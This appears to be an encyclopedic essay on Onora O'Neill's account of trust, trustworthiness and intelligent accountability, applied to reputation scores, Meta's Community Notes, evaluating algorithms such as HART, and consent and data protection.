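# Onora O'Neill on accountability and trust in a digital age

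## Trust, trustworthiness and accountability in O'Neill's account

Onora O'Neill (born 1941) is a philosopher in the tradition of Immanuel Kant, who held that people should act only on principles that everyone could adopt. She was principal of Newnham College, Cambridge, from 1992 to 2006, and entered the House of Lords in 1999 as a crossbencher, a member without a party. Outside academic philosophy she is best known for her work on trust in institutions. Politicians, companies and professional bodies often say that they want to rebuild public trust. O'Neill thinks they should instead aim to be trustworthy and to give people usable evidence that they are. From about 2017 she applied this argument to social media, personal data and online political campaigning.

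### Placing trust well

For O'Neill, to trust is to rely on someone in a particular matter without a guarantee. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, from her Reith Lectures on BBC radio, O'Neill (2002) says that people who have guarantees or proofs do not need to trust. Without a guarantee, people will sometimes trust the wrong person. Her article *Linking Trust to Trustworthiness* (2018) starts from this point. Trust is valuable when it is placed in trustworthy agents but damaging when it is placed in untrustworthy ones, so a rise in trust is not good in itself.

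O'Neill wants both trust and mistrust to be well placed. The financier Bernard Madoff was highly trusted while he took billions of dollars from his investors in a fraud that ran for almost two decades. In O'Neill and Bardrick (2017), *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency*, a British Academy briefing for business, O'Neill remarks that nobody would suggest more trust would have helped. Mistrust can also be misplaced. *What makes a Good Auditor?*, her lecture at Gresham College in London in March 2009, gives the example of parents who mistakenly thought the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella was more dangerous than measles, and so left their own and other people's children at risk of the disease.

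To place either well, people need some way of judging who is trustworthy, and O'Neill offers three tests: honesty, competence and reliability. Honesty concerns the claims and commitments someone makes, and competence concerns the tasks in question. The 2017 briefing defines a reliable person or institution as one that is consistently honest and competent. Someone can pass two of the tests and fail the third. In a 2013 talk transcribed by Digitalcast, O'Neill said that some of her friends are competent and honest, but she would not trust them to post a letter because they forget.

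Each test applies to a particular matter. In the Reith Lectures, O'Neill says she might trust a family doctor to diagnose and prescribe for a sore throat, but not for a heart attack. The doctor is equally honest in both cases, but the tasks demand different competence. She might likewise trust a bank with her current account but not with her life savings, and a schoolteacher to teach a child arithmetic but not citizenship. The question "Do you trust your doctor?" therefore has no single sensible answer unless it specifies the task.

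Opinion polls on trust record attitudes towards types of people. O'Neill's Gresham lecture cites a 2007 Ipsos MORI poll in which 90% of respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% said the same of journalists. A judgement about a particular doctor, who may have given the respondent excellent or dreadful care, should take account of the evidence, but respondents can report a general attitude accurately even if they have no evidence for it. The poll can therefore be a sound record of attitudes and still not help a person decide whom to rely on. Other people's trust is poor evidence for somebody who wants to avoid a fraud, since they may all have made the same mistake. O'Neill suggests that such surveys are useful to those who want to influence the respondents, such as political parties, advertisers and other campaigners.

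O'Neill's second complaint about polls is that people's conduct often contradicts their answers. For example, they say they do not trust hospital consultants but are cross when their operations are delayed. She accepts people's choices as some evidence of what they trust when they have alternatives, such as bottled water instead of tap water. Without alternatives, their conduct shows neither trust nor mistrust, so the only evidence is what they say. In the Reith Lectures, she concludes that the supposed crisis of trust is first of all a "culture of suspicion". A King's College London report on measuring trust adopts the phrase, saying that low survey scores may capture such a culture and need not signal a crisis in how people behave.

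None of this shows who is trustworthy. O'Neill concedes that evidence of untrustworthiness is much harder to gather than evidence about attitudes, because untrustworthy people have to hide their untrustworthiness to succeed at all. She does not claim to know whether institutions have become more or less trustworthy over time, and she thinks commentators who do claim to know generalise from a few scandals.

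Many philosophers would object that O'Neill has described reliance and left out trust. Wright (2010), in *Trust and trustworthiness*, holds that trust differs from reliance in the attitude of the person who trusts. That person takes what the philosopher Richard Holton called the "participant stance", roughly, treating the other as someone whose failure would be a betrayal. People rely on an alarm clock but do not feel betrayed when it stops. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* describes a related division between accounts that treat trust as a kind of belief and accounts that do not. If trust is partly an attitude towards a person, it need not follow the evidence. A father may lend his car to a son with a bad driving record in the hope that the gesture will make the son more careful. The father has not misjudged the evidence, because his trust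 does not rest on a prediction about how his son will drive.

This damages O'Neill's account if she means it to cover trust in general, but it does much less damage to her case about institutions. Wright limits his discussion to trust between individuals, and a saver choosing a bank cannot reform it by showing confidence in it; the saver needs to know whether the money is safe. Her tests are also not purely predictive. One of them, honesty, is a moral standard that a clock could not meet. The Reith Lectures separate honest mistakes from deception because deceivers fail to treat others as moral equals, an idea close to what Holton's stance is meant to capture.

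The objection does reveal a gap concerning motive. In the Gresham lecture O'Neill listed four things to look for: honesty, reliability, competence and motivation. The lists in the 2013 talk, the 2017 briefing and the 2018 article omit motivation. A bank that deals honestly only because it fears its regulator may meet the other three criteria for as long as the regulator is competent. Outsiders can seldom find out an institution's motives, which is some reason to leave motivation out, but the saver then depends on the regulator as well as the bank.

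### Accountability by targets

People are accountable when they are identifiable and obliged to answer to others for what they have done. In her Gresham lecture, O'Neill says accountability should do two things. It should create incentives for trustworthy conduct by finding and penalising untrustworthy conduct, and it should give people without expert knowledge evidence for deciding whether to trust. A financial audit can do both. Managers know they will face unwelcome consequences if the auditor qualifies the accounts, and investors who cannot inspect the books themselves can read the auditor's verdict. A system of accountability can also do only one of these things, or neither.

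In the Reith Lectures, O'Neill argued that much of British public administration failed at both. Over the previous two decades, governments had subjected schools, hospitals, universities and police forces to targets, performance indicators and league tables, and had extended the idea of audit from finance to almost every kind of work. She argued that although professionals were officially accountable to the public for the quality of their work, in practice they answered to regulators, government departments and funders for their performance on indicators chosen because they were easy to measure and control.

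An indicator of this sort stands in for something hard to measure, such as good teaching, and it distorts the work once funding or public standing depends on it. The institution finds easier ways to raise the figure than doing the work better, and it uses them. If one examination board sets easier papers, a school has reason to choose that board even if the syllabus is worse. If a hospital can shorten its waiting list fastest by concentrating on certain procedures, it has reason to do so even if other patients have a stronger medical claim. O'Neill adds that some requirements conflict outright. Hospitals had to put emergencies first and also faced criticism for postponing non-urgent operations, though nobody had given them the spare capacity to do both. The public then blamed professionals for responding to incentives that others had designed.

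League tables also fail as evidence for outsiders. A table that ranks schools by the average number of examination passes per pupil above a certain grade is easy to read, but it assumes that a given grade means the same in every subject, which O'Neill notes many people doubt. Other documents are too complex for anyone outside the profession to follow. Her example is the medical consent form, which patients sign without understanding it. The signature protects the hospital from liability. A shorter and honest explanation might have earned more trust but would not have satisfied the rules.

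Her argument from falling trust is weaker than the rest of her case against these systems. In both the Reith and the Gresham lectures, she points out that reported trust fell as accountability grew, and in the Gresham lecture she treats this as a sign that the remedy was wrong. But the figures come from the polls whose value she disputes, and she later read them differently. In the 2013 talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she said that the professions people mistrusted twenty years earlier, chiefly journalists and politicians, were still the mistrusted ones, and that judges and nurses were still highly trusted. The 2017 briefing likewise says that trust had changed little in recent years. In 2002 she could fairly say that she was judging the reforms by their own promise to restore confidence, but the polls are weak evidence of what the reforms did to the work.

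The argument from incentives needs more than examples to support it. O'Neill said in 2009 that research on which systems actually secure trustworthy performance would be far more useful than surveys of trust, and far more difficult. Without such research, it is hard to say whether targets did more harm than the looser arrangements they replaced, under which, she admits, some failures may never have come to light.

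O'Neill's alternative is what she calls intelligent accountability. An institution would have some freedom to govern itself in a way that suits its task, within a framework of financial and other reporting that is neither wholly standardised nor relentlessly detailed. Its members would give an account of their successes and failures to people with enough time and experience to assess the evidence, who would form an independent judgement and report it. External examiners in British universities, who are academics from elsewhere reviewing a department's marking, come close to this idea. O'Neill names them among those who lost influence when central quality assessment was introduced.

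The proposal gives little detail. In the Gresham lecture, O'Neill declined to say how accountability could be improved because, she said, the answer would differ between fields. The proposal also relies on the assessors, and she accepts that the question of who guards the guardians has no complete answer, so at some point people have to trust. She rules out serving the two purposes separately, with a searching audit for the professionals and public relations for everyone else. The expert's verdict has to reach other people in a form they can understand and test.

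### What recipients can check

Publication alone does not achieve that. Transparency, O'Neill says in the 2017 briefing, only puts content in the public domain, where people with little time or knowledge may be unable to find it, follow it or assess it. Five years later these became the three conditions of communication in *A Philosopher Looks at Digital Communication* (2022). The opening chapter, *Presuppositions of Communication*, sets them out:

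- **Accessible.** The message must reach its recipients, whether directly, through other people or through some technology.
- **Intelligible.** Sender and recipient must share enough of a language or other system of symbols.
- **Assessable.** Recipients must be able to interpret what they receive, and to check and challenge it.

O'Neill says that all communication must meet these conditions, including lies and propaganda. Assessability seems to come in degrees, which would explain how unassessable messages can flood the internet even though a message has to be assessable to succeed. Recipients can simply check what someone said, or they can go further and ask who said it, on what evidence and with what interest in the matter. A fraudulent message has to pass the first kind of check and does best if nobody can carry out the second.

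Her claim about digital technology concerns the searching kind. Online services let almost anyone reach a vast audience at almost no cost, but they also make it easy to hide or falsify where a message came from. A reader may understand every word of a post and still have no way to find out who wrote it or who paid for it. Writers, in turn, often cannot tell whom their words will reach, so they cannot judge what is safe to share.

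She does not present this as wholly new. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates complains that written words travel without their author, so nobody can question them. In a review of the book, *Rethinking the ethics of digital communication*, Aytac (2023) explains that printing made the problem worse, because a forger could publish a text under a respected name and readers who did not know the true author had nobody to hold to account. Over time, societies partly remedied this by making printers and publishers answerable for what they issued, and journalism developed norms of accuracy. O'Neill calls these publishers, editors and broadcasters intermediaries, meaning people or organisations that stand between speaker and audience. On her account, when the internet weakened their role, the public lost the people who had done much of its checking, and individual users cannot easily do that work themselves.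 Early internet enthusiasts had welcomed the intermediaries' decline as a gain for democracy.

O'Neill does not idealise the old intermediaries either. In the Reith Lectures, she complained that newspapers had escaped the accountability they demanded of everyone else and did not have to make their evidence accessible to readers. According to a University of Cambridge case study, she influenced the recommendations of the Leveson Inquiry of 2011–12 into the British press. She also anticipated her later argument in the 2002 lectures, saying that the new information technologies "dislocate our ordinary ways of judging one another's claims". Her 2022 book covers only communication between human senders and human recipients, and expressly sets aside the design of algorithms and artificial intelligence.

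### Duties before rights

If recipients must be able to check what others tell them, somebody has to make checking possible. O'Neill thinks this obligation is hard to express in recent ethics because recent ethics begins from rights. According to *A Philosopher Looks at Digital Communication*, Western discussion of ethics until the twentieth century began from the agent's question, "What ought I (or we) do?" For speech, the answers included telling the truth, keeping promises and respecting evidence, and avoiding deceit, defamation and discourtesy. After the Second World War, human rights became central instead. The two that bear mainly on communication are freedom of expression and privacy, and O'Neill writes in the preface that people now often treat the older standards as if these rights can override them.

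She resists because some duties, such as truthfulness and civility, have no corresponding right. When a borrower owes a lender ten pounds, the lender has a right to that money. But when a man posts a careless falsehood about a vaccine to a hundred thousand strangers, he does wrong, yet it is hard to name one of them whose right he has violated. Some false statements, such as fraud and libel, do violate rights, so the point holds best for speech to the public at large, which is the kind that digital technology has multiplied.

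An ethics built on freedom of expression and privacy therefore offers little guidance on the careless post. It protects the man's freedom to speak and perhaps his wish to stay anonymous. Expression also requires less of a speaker than communication does, since a person can express himself without trying to be understood, let alone trying to let others check what he says. A review in First of the Month quotes O'Neill on libertarian forms of populism that recognise no requirement to be accessible, intelligible or assessable to others. In Reisz's interview *Onora O'Neill* (2020), she calls it "bizarre" to suppose that nothing is wrong unless it violates someone's right, and complains that academics worried about privacy while the online system was "giving anonymity to the powerful".

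A note to *Trust and Accountability in a Digital Age* (2019) classifies truth-telling as a perfect duty, which in Kantian usage means one that leaves no choice about when to comply. Only a comparably weighty duty can qualify it. O'Neill illustrates this with a line of German verse that tells the reader always to practise loyalty and honesty, and observes that replacing "always" with "sometimes" would hardly do.

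She is equally doubtful about a rival approach that judges online speech by the harm it does. According to Aytac, she argues that the effects of a type of speech are too hard to predict, since many lies harm nobody and misinformation campaigns sometimes fail to do the intended damage. A standard such as accuracy applies whether or not the speech causes harm.

Mathias Risse, a philosopher at Harvard, accepts much of this but draws a milder conclusion. In his review of the book, he agrees that honesty, civility and tact are not best understood as demands that individuals make on one another, and that talk of human rights needs to be accompanied by more talk of duties or responsibilities. But he argues that once people see this, much of O'Neill's criticism of rights has been answered. He also thinks her history supports reconciling duties and rights, since the language of rights arose in response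 to states exploiting their citizens' sense of duty, and the two could now be brought back together.

O'Neill and Risse now disagree little about the list of standards. O'Neill has never rejected human rights; she chaired Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission from 2012 to 2016, and told Reisz that they matter but "are not all that matters". The success of Risse's reply depends on which responsibilities he adds. If they only correspond to existing rights, as a responsibility not to silence others does, truthfulness is still missing and her criticism stands. If they bind speakers even where nobody holds a matching right, he has granted her main point, and the two differ largely in emphasis.

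Neither version settles who should enforce a duty that no individual can claim. O'Neill says in her preface that the book is about the ethics of digital communication and not its regulation, so she does not offer a legal scheme. But she insists that the people with the power to control or fund what others see online should be identifiable, since otherwise nobody can call them to account for it.

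## Reputation scores, algorithms and the evidence for trust

People who cannot check a speaker or a product often rely on what others think, and online services have turned those opinions into scores. In August 2018 the *Washington Post* reported that Facebook was rating its users' trustworthiness on a scale from zero to one. A month later, in *Facebook's Trust Rankings Can't Be Trusted*, O'Neill objected to the use of reputational metrics, which are scores based on other people's opinions of someone or something. She argued that in most circumstances they are no shortcut to judging who is trustworthy.

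### When ratings are evidence

O'Neill argues that a reputation may not match the facts, as Madoff's did not. But she accepts that ratings can work for manufactured goods and for hotel or restaurant chains, on two conditions. First, the raters must have used, or tried to use, a standardised product or service, and must report their experience of it, not merely their attitude to it. Second, they must be a diverse and adequately representative range of users. A guest at a chain hotel knows whether her room was clean, and because the chain's rooms are much alike, her report is useful to the next guest. If only the chain's loyal customers post reviews, the average rating will be too high.

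The Madoff case suggests that the first condition is too weak. His clients had used his service and for years had a good experience of it. Hotel guests can see that a room is dirty, but investors may not notice that a fund is fraudulent until the money is gone. O'Neill can exclude Madoff because managing investments is not a standardised service. But a standardised vitamin pill that does nothing could still get sincere five-star reviews from a representative group of customers. Ratings seem to need a further condition, that people who use the product can tell when it has failed.

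### What Facebook's score measured

O'Neill describes Facebook's score as based on "the trustworthiness that other users ascribe to them", but the reporting from August 2018 describes it differently. Boing Boing quotes the *Post*'s interview with Tessa Lyons, the Facebook product manager in charge of fighting misinformation. Lyons said that if a user reported an article as false and a fact-checker agreed, Facebook might give that user's later reports more weight than those of someone who flagged articles indiscriminately, including true ones. Facebook wanted to weight reports this way because people often report stories they merely disagree with.

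Facebook disputed the *Post*'s account, though not on this point. In Gizmodo's *Facebook Pushes Back on Reporting About its User Trust Ranking*, a spokesperson calls the idea of a centralised reputation score "just plain wrong" and says the company had built a process to stop people gaming its reporting system. According to *Facebook flags users who try to 'game' fact-checking effort* (2018), that process relied partly on how often a user reported something as fake when fact-checkers had verified it. The *Post* had itself reported, in a passage that Digital Rights Monitor reproduces, that users had no single score and that this measure was one of thousands of behavioural clues.

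On this evidence, O'Neill misdescribed the score. It measured how reliable a user's reports of false news had been, judged against fact-checkers' findings. Facebook never published the method, so other users' opinions may have been among the other clues it used, but neither Lyons nor the spokesperson said so.

Her description does fit a different Facebook project of the same year. Techdirt's *Facebook Ranking News Sources By Trust Is A Bad Idea* reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, told news executives that Facebook had asked people whether they had heard of various publishers and whether they trusted them. Facebook then used the answers to promote or suppress those publishers' content. This was a reputational metric in O'Neill's sense, and her argument applies to it. People can have heard of a newspaper without having any experience of its accuracy, and news is not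 a standardised product, since a paper may report carefully on courts but not on medicine.

Such a score can mislead because it depends on who responds. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that supporters of a political page rate it trustworthy 90% of the time and opponents do so 10% of the time. If 800 supporters and 200 opponents respond, the page gets 720 favourable ratings from supporters and 20 from opponents, a score of 74%. If 200 supporters and 800 opponents respond, it gets 180 and 80, a score of 26%, even though it has published the same things. A representative sample would show which score to report, but that score would still measure the balance of opinion in the population, not the accuracy of the page.

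This argument does not apply to the score for users because it used a track record, which O'Neill's essay accepts as proxy evidence in some standardised cases. Two of her other concerns do apply. The first is that trust concerns a particular matter. Someone who is good at spotting false articles may still post false ones, so a record of accurate reporting supports relying on that person's reports and little else. The second is secrecy, since users could not see or challenge their scores. The Conversation's *Facebook has introduced a user trustworthiness score* proposes a more comprehensive personal score that users could view. That would address the secrecy but worsen the first problem, because a single figure for a person's general reputation does not show what that person is reliable about.

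### Agreement between people who usually disagree

In January 2025 Meta, Facebook's parent company, announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and introduce Community Notes, a system in which users attach short corrections or context to posts. Meta's *Community Notes*, an explanatory page updated in September 2026, sets out the rules. Contributors write notes of up to 500 characters, each with a link to a source, and other contributors rate them helpful or not helpful. Meta publishes a note only if enough contributors who have usually disagreed in past ratings agree that it is helpful. The United States is still the only country where the system has fully launched, although Meta has begun testing it in sixteen Latin American countries.

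Meta took its algorithm from X, formerly Twitter, whose own Community Notes began with a simple majority rule. In March 2022, as Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, record, the company replaced majority rule with a "bridging" algorithm, which rewards agreement across opposing groups. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) gives the model behind it, here in the one-dimensional form that X uses:

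$$\hat{r}(u,n) = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

The left side is the rating that the model predicts user *u* will give note *n*. On the right, μ is the average rating, *i<sub>u</sub>* is how generously the user tends to rate, and *i<sub>n</sub>* is how well the note does with users in general. The last two terms place the user and the note on a scale of disagreement, which the algorithm infers from past ratings. If both are on the same side, their product is positive and the model already predicts a favourable rating, so that rating does little to raise *i<sub>n</sub>*. A favourable rating from a user on the opposite side raises it more. A note needs a high *i<sub>n</sub>* to appear.

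Suppose users rated a note as they rated the political page above. A simplified version of the model splits the ratings into a shared component of 50% and a partisan component of 40 points, which is added for supporters (50 + 40 = 90) and subtracted for opponents (50 − 40 = 10). The shared component is 50% whichever group is larger, whereas the simple average swung from 74% to 26%. If both groups found a note helpful 80% of the time, its shared component would be 80%.

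This partly meets O'Neill's second condition, because the larger group can no longer win by numbers alone. But it corrects for only one division, which may be the wrong one. The Oversight Board's *Community Notes*, a 2026 opinion from the body that reviews Meta's moderation policies, relays an expert's warning that the algorithm might learn a divide over memes or a football star in a country whose serious conflict is political. The Board also warns that a shared prejudice against a minority could bridge two rival majorities.

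Community Notes does not meet her first condition. Raters judge whether a note is helpful, each note is different, and the rules don't require raters to open the link, so even raters with opposing views can agree on something false. Still, a published note gives readers a specific claim with a source they can check, which a trust score does not. Readers cannot find out who wrote the note, because Meta withholds contributors' names to keep attention on the content and to protect contributors from harassment. Anonymity matters less when readers can inspect the evidence, but it makes organised manipulation harder for outsiders to detect. The Board cites research on X which found that 5–20% of raters, acting strategically, could suppress helpful notes.

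Few Community Notes are published. By September 2025, according to Engadget's *Meta tests letting anyone rate Community Notes*, more than 70,000 contributors had written over 15,000 notes, and Meta had published 6% of them. The Institute for Democracy and Civil Society (2025) found that X had published 2,228 of 35,508 German-language notes, also 6%, with a median delay of 19 hours. A low rate is not necessarily a fault, since a strict threshold may be keeping out bad notes.

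A better test is to look for corrective notes on posts already known to be false. Indicator's *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* did this with posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. Only 3.0% of the Instagram posts had a note, against 20.5% on X. Those without one included false claims about children's vaccines and voter fraud in New York's mayoral election. Meta replied that it now labels twice as many posts a day as the fact-checking programme did and that its system is newer than X's. Both may be true, but in that case most of the extra notes are on other posts and don't help people who read these false claims.

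*Community Notes* (2025), a study of X's system across languages, cites emerging research that notes rated helpful also tend to be accurate, at least in some domains, but adds that the bridging algorithm does not address bias by omission. A published note is therefore probably modest evidence about a post, but readers can infer almost nothing from the absence of one. Opponents are least likely to agree on contested subjects, where readers most need help. ISD's *The trust consensus paradox* finds that people across the political spectrum appear to trust X's notes. By O'Neill's standard, that finding concerns attitudes, and the accuracy research is a better reason to rely on the notes.

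The people who write notes on X also rely on experts. The Oversight Board reports that professional fact-checkers are among the sources that published notes cite most often, so cutting support for fact-checking could weaken the notes as well.

### Claims about an algorithm and claims made by it

O'Neill herself has said little about algorithms or artificial intelligence. Her 2022 book sets both subjects aside, and its index lists a single page for each. An AI research centre hosted her Cambridge lecture, *Norms for Communication and Digital Technologies* (O'Neill, 2019), but the lecture concerned the standards that apply to people who communicate. In the Stories of Impact interview *The Ethics of Communication with Dr. Onora O'Neill*, she says she is "not a techie". She agrees with the interviewer that deepfakes (convincing fabricated recordings) are troubling, then turns to the harms of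 online content in general, where she worries that people who receive targeted messages have few ways of checking the source. She was also the key speaker in the philosophy session of the Institute for Ethics in AI's *AI and Judgement* (2023), an Oxford workshop on whether AI tools might enhance, replace or undermine human judgement. None of this amounts to an account of when to trust an algorithm.

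The statistician David Spiegelhalter has applied Onora O'Neill's ideas to algorithms. *Making Algorithms Trustworthy* (Spiegelhalter, 2018), a lecture to machine-learning researchers, begins with her view that organisations should not aim to increase trust. *Should We Trust Algorithms* (Spiegelhalter, 2020) separates the trustworthiness of claims made about an algorithm from that of claims made by it. These two kinds of claim need different evidence. A developer who says that a program predicts reoffending accurately is making a claim about the algorithm, whereas the program's classification of a particular prisoner as high-risk is a claim made by the algorithm.

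For claims about an algorithm, Spiegelhalter proposes four phases of evaluation, modelled on the testing of new drugs:

| Phase | Drug | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First safety tests on people | Performance on test cases |
| 2 | Effect on selected patients | Comparison with human judgement, and tests with users |
| 3 | Randomised trial against existing treatment | Controlled trial of its effect in practice |
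| 4 | Monitoring for side effects after approval | Monitoring for problems in routine use |

One of his examples is HART, the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, a British system that estimates the risk that someone will reoffend. It uses a random forest, a method that combines the predictions of many decision trees. *Should we trust algorithms* notes that critics strongly contest the reliability and fairness of such tools in policing. For HART, the first phase would compare its predictions with outcomes for people whose records its developers had not used to build it. The second would compare those predictions with police officers' judgements and check whether officers understood the output. In the third, some officers would decide with the tool and others without it, and researchers would compare the results. A tool can pass the first phase and fail the third, for example if officers follow it when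 it agrees with them and ignore it otherwise. The fourth would look for errors that emerge later, as patterns of crime or policing change.

A claim made by the algorithm is harder to check, because one case cannot settle it. If a program gives a man a 70% chance of reoffending and he does not reoffend, the estimate may still have been sound. An outsider can check whether about 70% of the many people given the same estimate went on to reoffend. Even then the data may mislead, since police records omit offenders who were not caught. The person relying on the estimate also needs to know how uncertain it is and which facts about the man produced it. Spiegelhalter calls the openness this requires "intelligent transparency", a phrase that TWIML's *Making Algorithms Trustworthy with David Spiegelhalter* traces to O'Neill.

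Facebook's score for users would have faced the same demands. It was an automated judgement about how far to believe a user's reports, and because it used fact-checkers' verdicts, it was a better kind of evidence than a poll. But Facebook gave outsiders no results to show whether the score worked, so they had to take the company's word for it.

Testing the tool doesn't show whether the people who run it deserve trust. In *Trustworthy humans and machines*, Degli-Esposti and Arroyo adopt O'Neill's call to trust the trustworthy and distrust the untrustworthy, but they distinguish dependable machines from trustworthy people. A dependable machine performs its intended functions without interference, and trustworthy people should design and operate it. Those people need benevolence as well as competence and integrity, a requirement that restores something like the test of motive O'Neill dropped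 from her later lists. Degli-Esposti and Arroyo also doubt that transparency gives much control to people who are highly dependent on others, such as citizens dealing with the police. A suspect who read every evaluation of HART and found the tool inadequate would still have no way to refuse its use. The evidence would be more useful to a court or regulator that could stop the police from using the tool.

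## Personal data and the limits of consent

The police can use a tool like HART without a suspect's agreement, but hospitals, researchers and companies often ask people before using information about them. O'Neill thinks that asking is not enough to protect privacy. She is also sceptical of data protection, the law that regulates how organisations use information about identifiable people, because she believes it depends on a distinction that nobody can draw.

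### What people agree to

In *Informed Consent and Genetic Information* (2001), O'Neill argues against relying on consent because people consent to an action under a particular description. Consent resembles belief in this way. A woman may believe that her doctor is kind without believing that her landlord is kind, if she does not know that they are the same man. Similarly, a patient who agrees to a genetic test when nobody has explained what a positive result means has not agreed to learn that he will develop an incurable disease, though the test may show this. Consent, O'Neill says, does not carry over to the logical implications, the consequences or the finer details of what someone agreed to. People therefore consent to rather little, which leaves little that their consent can justify.

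A patient who agrees to an operation may never have agreed to the scar, yet a competent surgeon does not wrong him by leaving one. O'Neill's argument is consistent with this, because it implies only that something besides consent must justify the scar. It therefore counts against people who treat a signature as the whole justification. She also denies that they can rely on tacit consent, since people stay silent for many reasons, including weariness and the fear of losing something if they object.

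Genetic information adds a difficulty because it is partly about other people. A woman who learns that she carries a genetic variant also learns that her identical twin carries it. Huntington's disease is an inherited, fatal brain disorder that usually appears in middle age. A young man's positive test may show that a parent without symptoms will develop it too, even if that parent had chosen not to find out. O'Neill considers giving relatives a say over such tests, but objects that they could then stop people from learning about their own health. She doesn't think this problem is unique to genetics, since exposure to an infection can also affect several people at once.

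O'Neill's remedy has two stages. The public would first approve a system for collecting and using data, and individuals would then consent to particular uses within it. Iceland's deCODE project, which linked genetic, health and genealogical records, worked this way, though she notes that critics objected to how it conducted the public stage. Even with public approval, people who supply the data must have a simple way to check that the organisation is doing what they agreed to, and to hold it to account if it is not. She rules out more small print because few people have the time or knowledge to read it.

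### Consent as a waiver

Manson and O'Neill (2007), in *Informational privacy and data protection*, treat consent more narrowly, as a way of waiving particular ethical or legal requirements. Surgeons must not cut people open, but a patient can waive that prohibition for one operation. A doctor must not tell an employer about a patient's illness, but the patient can ask the doctor to write the employer one letter about it. The doctor still may not tell anyone else, and must still write truthfully.

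On this view, consent waives an obligation, so before anyone designs a consent form, somebody has to work out what organisations owe to the people whose information they hold, and why. An organisation needs no consent to use information in a way that wrongs nobody. Nor does a patient's consent justify a use that would wrong a third party, such as a relative. The patient also has less to understand, because she needs to know which protection she is giving up, but not everything that might follow. That can still be a lot to ask, for instance if the letter would let her employer work out that she has a hereditary disease.

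### When information is personal

If consent waives obligations, it is natural to write rules about information as rules about actions, such as disclosing a secret or reading someone's letters. O'Neill drew this conclusion in *Is Current Data Protection Legislation Coherent?* (2011), a talk about health research. She complained that the Data Protection Act 1998 instead regulated almost anything an organisation might do with personal data, so whether it applied depended on which data were personal. In her example, a receptionist at a doctors' surgery should not call out a patient's home address, yet political parties can find the same address in the electoral register without the patient's consent. O'Neill argues that if an address is personal only in some contexts, the Act's division of information into personal and non-personal fails.

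The example does not establish this, because a law can class the address as personal in both places and still permit one disclosure and forbid the other. O'Neill's better argument concerns the definition of personal data. The Act counted data as personal if they related to a living individual who could be identified from them, alone or together with other information that the data controller (whoever decides why and how to use the data) had or was likely to obtain. Whether a record is personal therefore depends on what else its holder knows or is likely to learn, which can change without any change to the record.

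Medical researchers often face this problem. In reversible anonymisation, a hospital replaces patients' names with codes and keeps a key that links the two, so that it can add later test results to the right records. Researchers who see only the codes cannot tell who the patients are, but anyone with the key can. O'Neill reports that some people conclude such data can never satisfy the law, however well the hospital guards the key. Destroying the key may not be enough either, because the remaining details can still identify patients.

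Imagine a town of 60,000 people whose hospital publishes a nameless file showing every resident's date of birth, sex and diagnoses. If ages range across 80 years, the number of possible combinations of birth date and sex is

$$80 \times 365.25 \times 2 \approx 58{,}400$$

If the population filled these combinations evenly, the chance that a given resident shared hers with none of the other 59,999 would be

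$$\left(1-\frac{1}{58{,}400}\right)^{59{,}999} \approx 0.36$$

About 36% of residents, or 21,500 people, would have a combination that no one else shared. A neighbour who knew such a person's date of birth could find her record and read her diagnoses. If the file also showed which of ten equally popular surgeries each resident used, the share would rise to about 90%. Real populations are less even, so very old people would be easier to pick out, while people in the most common age groups would be harder to identify.

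O'Neill had reached a similar view of medical records by 2013, when King's Review published its interview with her, *Power and publication*. She said that nobody in the debates she followed still thought patient data could be anonymised and put in the public domain for researchers. She called the European approach to privacy "conceptually defective" because no clear criterion marks off personal information. That seems too strong. The arithmetic shows that identifiability is a matter of degree and depends on what other people know, but a law can allow for this by using the likelihood of identification as its test.

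### Inference and confidentiality

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, whether data count as personal depends on the means that someone is reasonably likely to use to identify a person. O'Neill (2017), in *Queen's Speech Debate*, told the House of Lords that this standard was an improvement, but she doubted that institutions could apply it in their daily work. She worried more that the threat to privacy had changed. Twenty years earlier, she said, privacy had mostly failed through disclosure, as when an employee sent a file to the wrong person. Now someone could infer personal information by combining clues from several sources, including sources that named nobody and that no data controller was responsible for.

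O'Neill returned to this when the Lords debated the Data Protection Bill later that year. She told them that controlling data controllers would not achieve the privacy they wanted. The minister replied that controllers would have to tell people how they used their data, keep records and show them to the regulator on request. He did not answer her point about data that no controller held.

The legal gap is narrower than O'Neill suggested. Under the GDPR, a company that gathers public data to draw conclusions about identifiable people becomes a data controller, so the law applies to it. But such inferences are hard to detect. A person whose employer has worked out from public posts that she is ill may never learn of it, and the regulator is unlikely to hear of it unless somebody complains.

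In an earlier general debate on the Bill, O'Neill spoke of a "fiction of consent" in commerce, where people tick a box to accept 45 pages they have not read. She found a different fiction in medicine, where the Helsinki Declaration, the World Medical Association's code for research, expects researchers to make sure that participants have understood a long list of matters, including the financial arrangements. She suggested that, in the long run, legislation based on a revised idea of confidentiality "might be more effective".

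O'Neill's 2011 talk explains how obligations of confidentiality would work. They protect whatever the parties to an exchange have agreed, or have a duty, to protect. The recipient may pass the information on only if the obligation goes with it, though the person who confided it can waive the obligation. Nobody has to decide whether the information is personal. A doctor could learn from past patients' records when treating a new patient, which O'Neill thinks the Data Protection Act 1998 made doubtful, but still could not gossip about those past patients.

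But confidentiality does not solve the problem of inference, because it binds only people who receive information in confidence, not a stranger who pieces together public clues. Nor would it clearly reduce the burden on medical researchers. English law already imposes a duty of confidentiality on doctors, and the special permissions that O'Neill described in 2011 exist to lift that duty, not to override data protection. Much of the burden she blamed on data protection therefore came from confidentiality, the principle she wanted to replace it with.

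A revised duty could be less demanding if it accepted weaker signs of consent. *Signalling Standards for Progress*, an article on the two bodies of law, describes a range from explicit agreement to silence, which may be enough where the risks are low and patients can easily object. O'Neill's warnings about tacit consent make it hard for her to accept silence as consent.

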